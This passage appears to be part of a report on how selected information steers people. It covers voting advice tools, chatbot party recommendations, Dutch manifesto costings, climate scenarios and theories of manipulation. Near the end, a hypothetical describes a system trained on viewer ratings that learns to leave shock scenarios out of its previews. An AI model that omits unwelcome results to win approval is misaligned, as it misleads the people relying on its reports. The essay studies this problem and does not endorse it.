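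The same experiment varied the heading above some statements. *Voting wiser* (van de Pol, 2016) reports that a heading with a right-wing slant made answers to the same statement slightly more right-wing, among people with both high and low political interest. Van de Pol argues that the statements themselves must have larger framing effects, because a heading contains only a word or two. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

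Scoring can change the result even if the questions and answers stay the same. The Danish Kandidattest treats the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the step from neutral to "agree". Suppose a voter agrees with three statements. One candidate strongly agrees with all three and is three steps away from the voter. Another agrees with two and disagrees with the third, and is two steps away, so the second candidate is the closer match. If the step to "strongly agree" counted only half as much, the first candidate would be 1.5 steps away and would be the closer match.

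Knudsen and colleagues tested this on artificial voters, made by copying real candidates' answers and changing some at random. Doubling the size of the step to "strongly agree" changed the best-matching candidate for up to 38 percent of these voters and the best-matching party for up to 22 percent. Larger steps favored parties with moderate candidates over those with more emphatic ones. An earlier study of a Danish tool, *It Takes So Little to Change So Much* (Astante, Sinatra and Sekara, 2026), found that the number of issues and the weights could also change the recommendations decisively.

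### Whether the advice changes votes

Changing the advice does not necessarily change votes. Knudsen and colleagues cite a study in which 45 percent of Danish users reported following the advice. But people who already supported the recommended party can follow it without changing their minds, and others may not know what influenced them.

Randomised experiments suggest a smaller effect. In most early ones, researchers encouraged some people to use a tool and later compared their party preferences with those of people who were not encouraged. Many found no effect. However, some people ignored the encouragement and some in the comparison group used a tool anyway, which weakened the comparison. The experiments also measured the effect on people who needed prompting, who may react differently from those who look for advice themselves.

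Germann, Gemenis and Mendez (2022), in *Does Personalized Information on Issue Congruence Affect Voting Preferences?*, avoided these problems by building experiments into working tools. They ran the experiments in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the UK before the 2019 European elections, and again before that year's British general election. The tools randomly assigned users to rate their likelihood of voting for each party, from 0 to 10, either before or after seeing their matches.

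In all six experiments, the advice moved people towards parties that matched them. Learning that a party was a strong match raised its rating by 0.25 to 0.5 points on average, and learning that it was a poor match lowered its rating by up to 0.5 points. People who were undecided or less interested in politics reacted more in only some of the experiments. In *The Effects of VAA Advice on Voters*, Tromborg and Jensen used the same design on a major Danish news website and described effects there as "surprisingly large".

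A rough calculation shows how much a change in advice might affect the vote. Suppose a selector could raise a party's share of recommendations by 27 percentage points, the full range for the Belgian Christian Democrats, and each new recommendation raised the recipient's rating of the party by half a point. If each point on the rating scale adds 10 percentage points to the chance of voting for the party, it would gain about 1.4 percentage points among users. If half the electorate used the tool, the party would gain about 0.7 points overall, which could decide a close election but is much smaller than the 27-point change in advice.

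Even this assumes that the effect lasts until polling day. Germann and colleagues asked treated users for their ratings soon after the results appeared and took no later measurement. Knudsen and colleagues estimate that changing the Danish tool's scoring could move 4 to 13 of the 175 seats elected in Denmark. Their estimate relies on survey evidence about how voters act on advice, so it may be too high.

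Voting advice tools may affect people's confidence more than their knowledge. Van de Pol found no clear evidence that users knew more about parties' positions one to five weeks later, but they did feel slightly better informed. If consequence previews have the same effect, people may feel sure they understand a policy after seeing only a selection of its results.

### Voting advice from chatbots

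General-purpose chatbots now also give voting advice. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, note that users can tell a chatbot which issues matter to them, whereas the builders of a traditional tool choose the issues. But those builders usually publish how they calculate a match, and nobody can fully explain why a language model recommended a particular party.

Atkinson and Saproza gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the positions of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the 2025 federal election on taxes, immigration and climate policy, and how important each issue was to them. The model recommended the same party as a conventional matching formula in just under 70 percent of cases. For a slim majority of people, the model's choice was closer to their stated views than the party they had voted for.

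The errors affected some parties more than others. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and BSW. The formula isn't a neutral standard, because it covers only the three issues for which the survey had suitable questions. The Belgian simulation suggests that the gap between Gemini and the formula might have been different with three other issues.

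*Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) describes a larger test from the last week of Japan's February 2026 election campaign. The researchers sent 36,300 requests for advice to five systems, all with access to web search. The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, one of which could also search the social network X.

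Each request described an invented voter by gender, region and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Most also gave the voter's left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of 12 issues. The system had to choose one of 11 parties. When the request included no opinion, four of the five systems recommended the Japanese Communist Party less than 2 percent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini did so 7 percent of the time. The table shows how some left-leaning opinions changed these rates.

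| Opinion in the request | Change in Communist recommendations across the five systems |
|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations to politics | +34 to +100 percentage points |
| Keep the pacifist constitution unchanged | +37 to +98 points |
| Spend on welfare instead of more defence | +58 to +87 points |
| Accept more foreign workers | −7 to +6 points |
| Remove the consumption tax on food | −7 to +6 points |

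The pattern was strong but did not cover every left-leaning opinion. Gender and place of residence made little difference.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the systems could reach. The Communist Party's website, which includes its newspaper, Akahata, is fully open, while major Japanese news organisations restrict access by AI systems, mainly over copyright. The party's site was among the most cited, and the systems sometimes classified its pages as news media. If this explanation is right, the party influenced the advice by leaving its material open when news organisations restricted theirs, and no one at the AI companies had to favour it.

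Some of their own results suggest this is only part of the explanation. The version of Grok without access to X cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet left-leaning opinions raised its Communist recommendations by about 60 points on average, as much as in any other system. In March, Miyazaki and Hall repeated the experiment with web search turned off. The pattern became much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but stayed about as strong in GPT-4o Mini and Grok. It was also about as strong without search in the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. These models must have learned the association in training, perhaps partly from the same open pages.

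Which remedy would work depends on the cause. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) recommends that election commissions publish comparable data on parties' positions in a form AI systems can read. This would help a model that relies on what it finds online, but might do less for one that already associates left-wing views with the Communists.

Asking the systems to name only one party probably contributed too. On every issue where the Communists leaned left, other parties, most consistently the Social Democrats, shared their position, so a single opinion often matched several parties equally. Berdoz and colleagues found that Smartvote's rule for breaking ties could by itself raise visibility in the results by up to 210 percent. A chatbot that listed every party sharing the voter's opinion would have let the voter choose among them.

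## Official forecasts: how Dutch manifesto costings and climate scenarios chose what to show

Official forecasts calculate what a choice would lead to, so they are closer than voting advice tools to what an AI-made preview offers the public. Dutch costings of party manifestos and the scenarios behind climate projections have both been around long enough for critics to find faults in what was selected and for the selectors to respond. We can learn from these histories how a selection steered people, what motivated it and how well later corrections worked, but not how many votes or values it changed, because there is no identical election without the costing to compare against.

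### How CPB costs a manifesto

CPB, the Dutch government's economic forecasting bureau, first analysed election plans in 1986, when it covered three parties in 25 pages. By 2021 it was calculating the effects of 1,457 measures from ten parties, according to *Evaluatie Keuzes in Kaart 2022-2025* (Overvest, Meijerink and Messelink, 2022), CPB's own evaluation of that year's analysis. The twelfth edition in the series, which CPB calls "Charted Choices" in English, is the 308-page *Keuzes in Kaart 2027-2030* (CPB, 2025).

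Much of CPB's work is turning promises into measures it can calculate. It does this in talks with each party, much as organisers of some citizens' forums negotiate briefing material with opposing sides. CPB's *Keuzes in Kaart 2025-2028* (2023) gives the timetable for the 2023 election. Parties submitted their measures on 21 August. On 26 September they saw the budget effects and could change their plans. On 23 October they saw the effects on the wider economy and could again adjust their plans, but only slightly. One of CPB's models is a microsimulation of 100,000 households, and another estimates growth, wages and jobs.

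These exchanges stay confidential. CPB argues that parties need privacy so they can drop a measure if they discover it has unwanted effects. But voters see only the version each party settled on after seeing its own results twice. Unlike the audience in Dai and colleagues' model, Dutch voters can at least find out how many rounds there were, and CPB does the calculations instead of the party.

CPB's rules also limit what can appear. In 2025 it left out most measures worth less than €200 million and anything that only the European Union could decide. It capped unspecified cuts to the civil service and subsidies, because the analysis wouldn't show what such cuts would do. It assumed every measure could take effect within the next four-year term. CPB admits this is unrealistic, since the tax authority and other agencies would need many years for the larger reforms. It tells readers not to treat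 the results as forecasts.

### A rise that looks like a cut

CPB compares each package with a baseline of unchanged policy. In the 2025 edition, public spending on health care started at €119.8 billion in 2026, and the baseline added €16.1 billion by 2030. All ten parties would also increase spending, by amounts ranging from €6.4 billion under the centre-right VVD to €17.9 billion under the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, the only party above the baseline. Yet DutchNews' *How do Dutch political parties aim to boost spending on defence?* (2025) reported that almost all of them planned "healthcare cuts" and that only GroenLinks-PvdA was prepared to increase the budget.

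The word "cuts" is partly justified, because the baseline includes new treatments that patients would receive under current law. Spending €9.7 billion less than the baseline, as the VVD would, would affect those patients. But the word may mislead readers, because no party's plan would shrink the health budget.

The choice of comparison also changed how much poverty appeared to rise under the VVD's plans. Jaspers (2025), in *Politieke partijen zwelgen in de schijnwerkelijkheid van het Centraal Planbureau*, describes the GroenLinks-PvdA leader, Frans Timmermans, saying on television that the VVD would push more than 150,000 people into poverty. CPB put poverty in 2030 at 3.5 percent under the VVD's plans and 2.6 percent in the baseline, a gap of roughly 160,000 people in a country of 18 million. DutchNews' *Election watch* (2025) compared the 3.5 percent with a current rate of 2.8 percent,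 an increase of about 125,000 people. The costing revealed a trade-off under either comparison, and a VVD member of parliament accepted that poverty would rise, saying, "We are making different choices."

Some of the people Overvest and colleagues interviewed thought the baseline for health spending was too high or favoured health care over other spending. Patients are legally entitled to care that keeps up with medical science, so the baseline lets health spending grow faster than the economy while other budgets shrink relative to the economy. Overvest and colleagues reply that the baseline follows existing policy, but concede that the policy isn't neutral between kinds of spending. Unlike an agenda setter who benefits from a bad fallback, CPB has no proposal of its own to pass, but its baseline still affects which parties have to defend themselves.

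In 2021 there were two official baselines. CPB included policy up to 13 November 2020 and reported results for 2025. The environmental assessment agency, PBL, included policy only up to May 2020 and reported results for 2030. Parties that took part in both analyses found the combination confusing and prone to error.

### Education and research as pure cost

The best-documented complaint about CPB's metrics concerns education and research. CPB counted what parties would spend on them but not the later benefits, so extra money for schools only worsened a party's budget figures.

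Erasmus Magazine's *New CPB analysis a step forward for education and research* traces the criticism of CPB's method to the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) in 2013. Its president at the time, Hans Clevers, mocked the method, under which four years of schooling added no economic value to an eight-year-old. Prime Minister Mark Rutte agreed with the academy, but CPB had no obvious replacement for the method.

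Press coverage made the results matter more by treating them as a contest. For instance, NL Times' *Political parties want higher burdens on companies in election plans* (2021) named the three parties whose programmes scored highest on economic growth. The next day, Boot and Van Praag (2021) pointed out in *Politici gebruik die CPB doorrekening als basis niet als bijbel* that education and R&D were "invisible" in the model. In their title, they urge politicians to use the costing as a basis and not as a bible.

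In February 2023, a KNAW committee chaired by Mirjam van Praag presented its advice to the government on the value of science, as Erasmus Magazine reported in *KNAW science is not just a cost item* (2023). Van Praag said that thousands of studies put the financial return on an extra year of education at 6 to 10 percent, and that leaving that return out amounted to rounding it down to zero. The committee wanted the government's planning agencies to start using such studies immediately, and to report on broader goals such as health and social cohesion even without precise figures.

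CPB had a serious reason for caution. Ministerie van OCW's *Wetenschapsbudget* (2023), a letter to parliament from the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, summarises a CPB study which concluded that models of the whole economy couldn't yet reliably estimate how R&D policy affects productivity. Dijkgraaf accepted the difficulty but objected to costings that showed the costs and hid the benefits. The study, *Kwantificeren economische baten van R&D-beleid*, didn't cover education, so its findings about research didn't justify ignoring the returns to schooling, for which the evidence was much better.

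It is less clear that parties cut education to improve their results. Van Praag said the committee had heard "in the corridors" that this was tempting, which is weak evidence. CPB's *Charted Choices 2025-2028* (2023), the English summary of that year's costings, shows that many parties raised education spending and only the VVD and the Christian Democrats (CDA) lowered it. But five of the eight parties cancelled all the money left in the National Growth Fund, which the government had set up for long-term investment in areas such as knowledge and innovation. They may have done so because CPB credited them with the savings and ignored the lost returns, or because they had better uses for the money.

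The same gap appeared outside election campaigns. When members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, asked how cuts to education and innovation would affect growth, the government said it relied on CPB's projections. It had made no separate calculation for the cuts.

### Arrows for human capital

In 2025 CPB began to show effects it could not reliably quantify. It added human capital, largely people's knowledge and skills, to the indicators it presents as arrows on a five-point scale. The table compares the arrows with planned changes in education spending, including the baseline increase of €1.1 billion.

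| Party | Education spending, 2027–2030 | Long-term human capital |
|---|---|---|
| D66 (social liberals) | +€6.2 billion | Two arrows up |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | +€4.1 billion | Two arrows up |
| Volt (pro-European) | +€3.9 billion | Two arrows up |
| JA21 (right-wing) | +€3.0 billion | One arrow up |
| NSC (centrist) | +€1.9 billion | No change |
| SGP, CDA, ChristenUnie and BBB | +€0.8 to +€1.5 billion | No change |
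| VVD | −€0.4 billion | One arrow down |

An arrow can reflect more than the amount spent. NSC put most of its extra money into adult education, and CPB expected some of that money to replace what people were already paying for their own training.

Van Praag told Erasmus Magazine that CPB seemed to have adopted most of the committee's recommendations and that the arrows partly solved the problem. Research still has no arrow, and CPB's model covers measures whose main purpose is to build human capital, such as school funding, but excludes the effects of science policy. JA21 received an upward arrow despite deep cuts to schemes that promote R&D, which CPB reported only in the text. The model also leaves out limits on international students, many of whom stay in the Netherlands to work. Van Praag added that education's contribution to democracy and the rule of law is still missing.

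The arrows also hide the size of the differences between parties. For hours worked, which CPB does calculate, a fall of at least 3 percent gets two downward arrows and a fall of between 1 and 3 percent gets one. Hours fell by 3.0 percent under GroenLinks-PvdA's plans, 2.9 percent under Volt's and 1.4 percent under JA21's. On these rounded figures, GroenLinks-PvdA gets two arrows and Volt gets one, although they are almost level, and Volt gets the same single arrow as JA21.

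After the campaign, CPB and PBL's *Analyse coalitieakkoord 2026-2030* (2026) applied the new indicator to the next government's plans. There is little sign so far that the indicator has changed what parties propose. The three parties with two upward arrows in 2025 had also proposed the largest increases in education spending in 2023, and the VVD proposed cuts in both years.

### What parties submit and why some refuse

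CPB chooses the metrics, but the parties choose which plans to submit. Some interviewees told Overvest and colleagues that parties submitted measures they didn't support or withheld ones they did. In October 2025 the current affairs programme Nieuwsuur found that JA21 had given CPB plans that differed from its manifesto, DutchNews reported. The manifesto promised a corporate tax rate of 20 percent, €12 billion for housing and infrastructure, and two public television channels. The submitted plans had a rate of 22 percent, €500 million for housing and infrastructure, and no public broadcasting.

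JA21's leader, Joost Eerdmans, called the costing "a separate project" and said voters could easily compare it with the manifesto. But few voters are likely to check a 308-page report line by line. CPB says on the report's opening page that it analyses the measures parties submit, not their published manifestos, so its figures for JA21 could be correct and still describe a programme the party wasn't campaigning on.

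Overvest and colleagues also discuss gaming, in which parties adjust their plans to get better results from the models. They argue that this can improve policy if the models are realistic and does harm only when parties exploit a model's flaws. By that standard, cutting education spending to improve the budget figures would have been harmful gaming, because the model left out a benefit that economists knew about.

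Other parties have refused to take part. DutchNews' *More parties say no to manifesto economic impact checks* (2023) reports some of their reasons. Socialist Party leader Lilian Marijnissen didn't want a tug of war over a percentage point of growth. The animal-rights party PvdD said that "not everything of value can be expressed in money". Pieter Omtzigt, who went on to found NSC, thought CPB had too much influence over policy. DutchNews' *CPB analyses eight election manifestos, public finances stable* (2023) also reports the complaint that CPB's models are "neo liberal" and lists the farmers' party BBB, Denk and the far-right PVV and FvD among those that declined.

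On the right, Wynia's Week's *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA en benadelen JA21* raises a different objection, that CPB assesses every programme against the same long-term growth trend. A party that expects its tax cuts to raise that trend therefore has much the same complaint as a party that wants to invest in schools.

From 1986 to 2021, the parties that took part in the costings held between 81 and 100 percent of the seats in parliament. That share was about 69 percent in 2023 and 66 percent in 2025, even though NSC and BBB joined that year. Voters can compare the participating parties, but the costings leave out some of the most popular alternatives.

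The PVV won the most seats in 2023 even though it had no costing results. Under the unraveling argument, voters would have assumed that it had bad results to hide. But a party that publicly rejects the costings as a measure gives voters another explanation for its silence, and some voters may never have looked at the costings.

### CPB's defence

Parties take part voluntarily, and CPB's *Charted Choices 2022-2025* stresses that the same method applies to every participant. No party can look better by assuming faster growth than its rivals. CPB publishes its rules before the parties submit their plans and describes its models afterwards. It also warns that the costing is not a voting guide, and that the direction and relative size of the differences between parties matter more than the exact figures.

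These are good protections against favouritism and false precision, but they don't answer the academy's objection. A metric that ignores the returns on education favours parties that cut education, even if it is applied to every party in the same way. The fault-tree experiments suggest that the warnings may not help much either.

Overvest and colleagues found that the costings were widely appreciated, mainly because they force parties to be specific. Their interviewees also found some rules arbitrary and the text too difficult for the general public. But CPB was evaluating its own work, and the sample favoured its supporters. It invited the ten parties that had taken part in the costings and three that had declined, and all seven that agreed to be interviewed were from the first group.

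### How a high climate scenario became "business as usual"

Climate researchers face a stricter limit on what they can show, because detailed models take so much computing time that they can run only a few scenarios. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, used to commission its own scenarios. It turned to the research community for the next set, and experts meeting in the Dutch town of Noordwijkerhout in 2007 agreed on four (Moss and colleagues, 2010). They took these from published studies and named them after the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre: 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5.

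The selectors wanted an even number of climate scenarios so that nobody would mistake a middle one for the best estimate, but many people treated the top one, RCP8.5, as the best estimate instead. RCP8.5 was near the upper end of published scenarios without climate policy. It combined a large population and slow technological progress with heavy coal use.

People misread RCP8.5 as the "no change" baseline partly because the other three scenarios assumed that emissions would be held down. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed it, also used the phrase "business as usual" in 2011, though for a deliberately high case. Climate modellers prioritised RCP4.5 and RCP8.5, so researchers who studied floods or harvests had the most data for those two. They often presented RCP4.5 as a world with climate policy and RCP8.5 as a world without it.

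People could use RCP8.5 without wanting to exaggerate. Strong warming makes effects easier to distinguish from natural variation, and the designers of a sea wall need to know about bad cases. RCP8.5 suited those purposes, but it was a poor forecast of what would happen if policy stayed the same.

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as the likely outcome. RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and led to nearly 5°C of warming, while existing policies were expected to lead to about 3°C. The choice of baseline affects how people judge a policy, because a plan that limits warming to 2°C would prevent about three degrees of warming compared with RCP8.5 but about one degree compared with existing policies.

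Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the scenario's, and that it remained the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were lower than in the scenario. Even a perfect match so far would be weak evidence about 2100, because most of the scenario's extra coal use comes later.

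The IPCC partly accepted the criticism in 2021. It described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, given recent changes in the energy sector, but kept an updated version of the scenario among its five main ones.

The scenarios designed for CMIP7, the next round of climate modelling, go further. Detlef van Vuuren of PBL and colleagues propose a highest scenario with lower emissions than the old one, which they no longer consider plausible because renewable energy has become cheaper and climate policy has spread. A medium scenario continues current policies, which gives researchers a baseline designed to represent "no change". But the older studies are still in the literature, and a language model that drafts climate scenarios from it could easily repeat their label.

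## Where informing ends and manipulating begins

Most of the researchers who called RCP8.5 "business as usual" were not trying to mislead anyone, and CPB had a serious reason for leaving out the returns on research. A selector who deletes a scenario because it embarrasses a minister seems to be doing something worse, even if the public gets an equally lopsided picture.

Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, major revision March 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as trickery, pressure or influence that bypasses reason. The entry notes that choosing which information to present might be manipulative even when the information is accurate. Nutrition labels may lead people to choose food for their health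 instead of its taste, and a preview that reports only one metric could have a similar effect.

### Four selectors

The accounts are easiest to compare on the same cases. In the earlier invented example, policy A raises average income more in good years, and policy B leaves far fewer households worse off in an economic shock. Four selectors prepare previews:

- The hider has simulated the shock, sees that policy A does badly in it, and deletes it to win support for A.
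- The film-maker favours B and reports all three scenarios correctly, but opens the preview with a film about a family that loses its home in the shock. The simulation supports every detail.
- The template user shows only the boom and steady scenarios because the office's standard chart has two columns.
- The campaigner shows the same two scenarios under the heading "The case for policy A".

The hider, the template user and the campaigner publish identical figures, so any difference between them must come from something other than accuracy.

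### Hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator affects people without their noticing and "in a way they couldn't easily become aware of". In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they describe online manipulation as using information technology to influence decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how people make them.

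The hider fits this description well. Viewers don't know that anyone simulated a shock, they can't easily find out, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that they will think little about what is missing. The campaigner doesn't fit, because the campaigner states the aim in the heading and anyone who wants the other side's case can look for it.

Whether the film-maker is manipulating viewers depends on what has to be hidden. The film is obvious, but few viewers would notice that it had made a shock seem more likely. The Stanford entry says the account works well for framing effects and cognitive biases, which suggests that the film counts as manipulation. The template user's influence is hidden even from the template user, but it is odd to say that someone unknowingly exploits a weakness.

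The usual objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are manipulative even though their targets notice them. Previews rarely involve these tactics, so the objection matters less here than for a general theory. A bigger problem is that, under this definition, whether an influence counts as manipulation depends on how alert the audience is. If the public learned to assume the worst about any missing scenario, deleting one would no longer be a hidden influence, although the act would be exactly the same.

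### Trickery

In 1996 Robert Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it is on something that matters less to the choice at hand. The ideal for attention makes the account useful for previews of possible futures, because whoever selects them can misdirect attention without causing any false belief.

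On this account, the film should be judged by how likely a shock is. If the chance is one in two, viewers are right to come away worried, and the film may have corrected a tendency to skim past rows of numbers, but at one in a thousand the same film causes fear out of proportion to the risk. Emotional material isn't always a trick. The Stanford entry gives the example of graphic smoking warnings, which don't seem clearly manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new.

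Supporters of the account disagree about who decides what counts as a fault. Noggle, in 1996, and Claudia Mills judge by whether the influencer thinks the resulting belief, emotion or reason is a bad one. Others, including Jason Hanna, apply an objective standard. Suppose a selector leaves out a shock, sincerely thinking that it won't happen and that viewers would panic if they saw it. By Noggle's 1996 standard, this isn't manipulation, because the selector is trying to give people sound beliefs. By an objective standard, whether it is manipulation depends on whether the risk really was negligible. Selectors who leave things out "to avoid confusing people" are probably more common than those who knowingly deceive, so a standard based on the selector's own beliefs would excuse a lot of lopsided previews.

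Whether the campaigner is manipulating people also depends on sincerity, regardless of the honest heading. A campaigner who thinks a shock is too unlikely to matter offers what they believe are good reasons. One who knows that the shock ruins the argument offers what Mills calls "bad reasons, disguised as good". The template user isn't trying to influence anyone, so there is no trick.

### Indifference

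Michael Klenk looks at why the influencer chose a particular method. In a 2022 account, Klenk argues that manipulators disregard whether their method reveals reasons for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulators wish. Klenk originally called this carelessness but came to prefer "indifference", explaining in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care.

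Klenk's example is someone who shares fake news to show that they belong to a group. They may not be trying to make anyone believe it, but they also didn't choose it to reveal reasons. The same could be true of accurate news. A minister's office that picks whichever scenario did best in a focus group is indifferent in this sense, even if that scenario is the most informative.

The hider is therefore manipulating people. The film-maker is too if they chose the film only because it worked on test audiences, but not if they chose it to show what losing out would mean for a real household. The campaigner is manipulating people only if they would have used whatever argument won votes.

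The template user is harder to classify. A ministry that wants policy A to pass and doesn't care whether its chart reveals the relevant reasons meets Klenk's description of manipulation, even if it deletes nothing. A statistics office with no preference between A and B is careless in the everyday sense, but it doesn't meet the description because it isn't trying to get viewers to do anything.

| Selector | Hidden influence | Trickery | Indifference |
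|---|---|---|---|
| Hider | Manipulates | Manipulates, unless they sincerely think the shock irrelevant and the standard is their own belief | Manipulates |
| Film-maker | Probably manipulates | Manipulates if the film gives the shock too much weight | Manipulates if they chose the film only for its effect |
| Template user | Unclear: the influence is hidden, but nobody exploits it | Does not manipulate | Manipulates if they want A to win and don't care what the chart reveals |
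| Campaigner | Does not manipulate | Manipulates if they know the shock undermines their case | Manipulates if any winning argument would do |

AI systems will probably make cases like the template user's more common. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, a post in the same series as *Rethinking Manipulation*, warns that people who use generative AI without bad intentions risk "unwitting manipulation". Another post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, focuses on non-accidental influence, which is a broader category than intended influence.

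Suppose a developer trains a system to produce previews that viewers rate highly. Viewers dislike gloomy charts, so the system learns to leave out shocks. Nobody decided to hide them, but the system omits them because of how viewers react. Klenk's approach explains what is wrong here better than an account that requires someone to try to trick viewers.

People can judge a preview without first settling these disagreements. The Stanford entry quotes Anne Barnhill's advice that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the specific feature that makes an influence seem manipulative and ask whether that feature is a problem.

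Calling a preview manipulative doesn't settle whether it is wrong, either. Most philosophers reject the view that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The entry's example is an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But good results don't always excuse manipulation. Massimo Renzo argues that people can be manipulated into doing the right thing for the wrong reason, as the hider's audience would be if policy A really was better. A flood agency might be justified in showing an alarming film while the water is rising. Such a film would be much harder to justify from a government with six months to debate a tax reform, because it has time to persuade people honestly.

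### The argument that no presentation is neutral

Selectors can reasonably reply that they have to choose something. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of a nudge, made this argument with a school cafeteria in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Children tend to take the food they see first, and some food has to come first. A doctor describing an operation has the same problem. Patients may be more willing to have it if they hear that 90 percent of patients survive than if they hear that 10 percent die, and a doctor who gives both figures still has to say one first.

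Thaler and Sunstein considered having the cafeteria's manager arrange the food so that children would pick what they would have chosen on their own. But the children's choices depend on the arrangement, so there may be no independent choice to copy. Someone selecting which futures an AI shows faces the same problem when people have no settled view about how many households they would let lose out to raise average income by a point.

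The Stanford entry answers with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't avoid bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps the rival out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, every preview influences people, but that doesn't excuse a selector who uses that influence to get a particular result.

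The story shows that some selections are worse than others, but it doesn't identify a good one. Jones's bump is obviously wrong because it is deliberate and harms someone. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level also acts deliberately, but the children may benefit.

Even if selectors can't avoid influencing viewers, they can reduce the influence of some of their choices. A preview can show both the survival rate and the death rate, and software can randomize which one each viewer sees first. The order still influences each viewer slightly, but the effects roughly cancel out across a large audience. The argument that neutrality is impossible is therefore weak for wording, order and units. It is much stronger for scenarios and metrics, because there is no complete list of them to sample from at random.

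Even when some selection is unavoidable, it can be more or less extreme. The Belgian broadcaster's voting questionnaire was close to the average of the half a million alternatives. A version that recommended the Christian Democrats twice as often as the average would have required a better defence than the need to choose some statements.

### Would the effect survive disclosure?

One practical test is whether a preview would have the same effect if viewers knew how the selector had chosen its contents. Alan Strudler came close to this test in 2005, arguing that an influence is manipulative if it works "only because the person is unaware" of how it works. The hider clearly fails, because telling viewers "we deleted the scenario in which policy A does badly" would reduce support for A. The campaigner does better, because the heading already discloses the slant.

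But a vague disclosure may not undo the effect of an omission. The students in the fault-tree experiment read a warning that the list was probably incomplete, and still gave the missing causes far too little weight. A preview shouldn't pass just because it included a footnote that viewers ignored. A fair test would show them the missing results. In the invented example, A would lose its lead if the shock were added.

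Some influences work even when they are fully disclosed. Viewers may know that the film-maker picked the most upsetting true story and still be unable to stop thinking about it. In the experiment with politically biased chatbots, recognising the bias gave people little protection. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still convicts 60 percent of defendants. The test therefore catches selectors who rely on people's ignorance, but it can miss those who rely on a known weakness or on controlling which evidence exists.

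Thaler and Sunstein proposed a related rule, borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls, that a government should not adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. This rule is easier to apply because it doesn't require an experiment. But it is also easier to pass, since a selector who sincerely believes that a shock scenario would cause panic may be willing to say so.

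### Would the selector accept the same rule from an opponent?

Suppose the chance of a shock is 8 percent, and the hider defends deleting it by citing a rule that previews should leave out anything less than 10 percent likely. This reasonable-sounding rule changes which option appears to leave fewer households worse off. Without the shock, 15 percent of households end up worse off under A and 16.5 percent under B. With the shock included at its true probability, the figures are 17.4 percent for A and 16.9 percent for B.

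The reversal test applies when someone hides a possible future because its probability falls below a cutoff. If they would object to an opponent using the same cutoff to remove an 8 percent chance that policy B would fail, they are using the rule as an excuse.

This test doesn't require a preview to make both policies look equally good. If policy A is a gamble and policy B isn't, a preview that follows an even-handed rule will contain worse news about A, and A's supporters have no grounds for complaint. Requiring one good and one bad scenario for each policy would make a risky policy and a safe one look more alike than they are.

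But selectors can write a rule that sounds general and affects only one side. For example, a rule to "leave out disruptions to foreign trade" would protect any policy that depends on exports. Committing to the rule before seeing the results makes this harder, though selectors may still guess which policy it will help.

A rule can also be slanted even if everyone would accept it. The template user easily passes the reversal test because the two-column chart presents every policy the same way, but the chart still favours policies that do well in good years. CPB's old method for education had the same flaw.

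### Would viewers endorse the process afterwards?

It seems natural to ask the people affected whether the process was fair. If they understand how the selector made the preview and are glad to have seen it, an outsider may seem to have little reason to object.

A preview can change the values that people use to judge it. Suppose the chance of a shock is 20 percent. Policy A then offers 0.8 points more average income than B but leaves 3.4 more households in every 100 worse off. That is about 4.3 extra losing households for each extra point of income. Before seeing any preview, a voter would accept at most two, so they would choose B. A preview full of stories about rising incomes persuades the voter to accept five. The voter now chooses A and, judging by the new values, thinks the preview led to the right decision.

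If the voter had seen a preview that didn't change their values, they would have chosen B and been just as satisfied. Viewers would approve of either preview, so their approval can't show which was better. People may also be poor judges of the process itself, as the conspiracy experiment suggested.

Some older definitions have trouble with the same case. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Robert Goodin's 1980 test is whether an influence is deceptive and goes against the presumed will of the people subject to it. When a policy is new, people may have no inclination or will for a selector to override.

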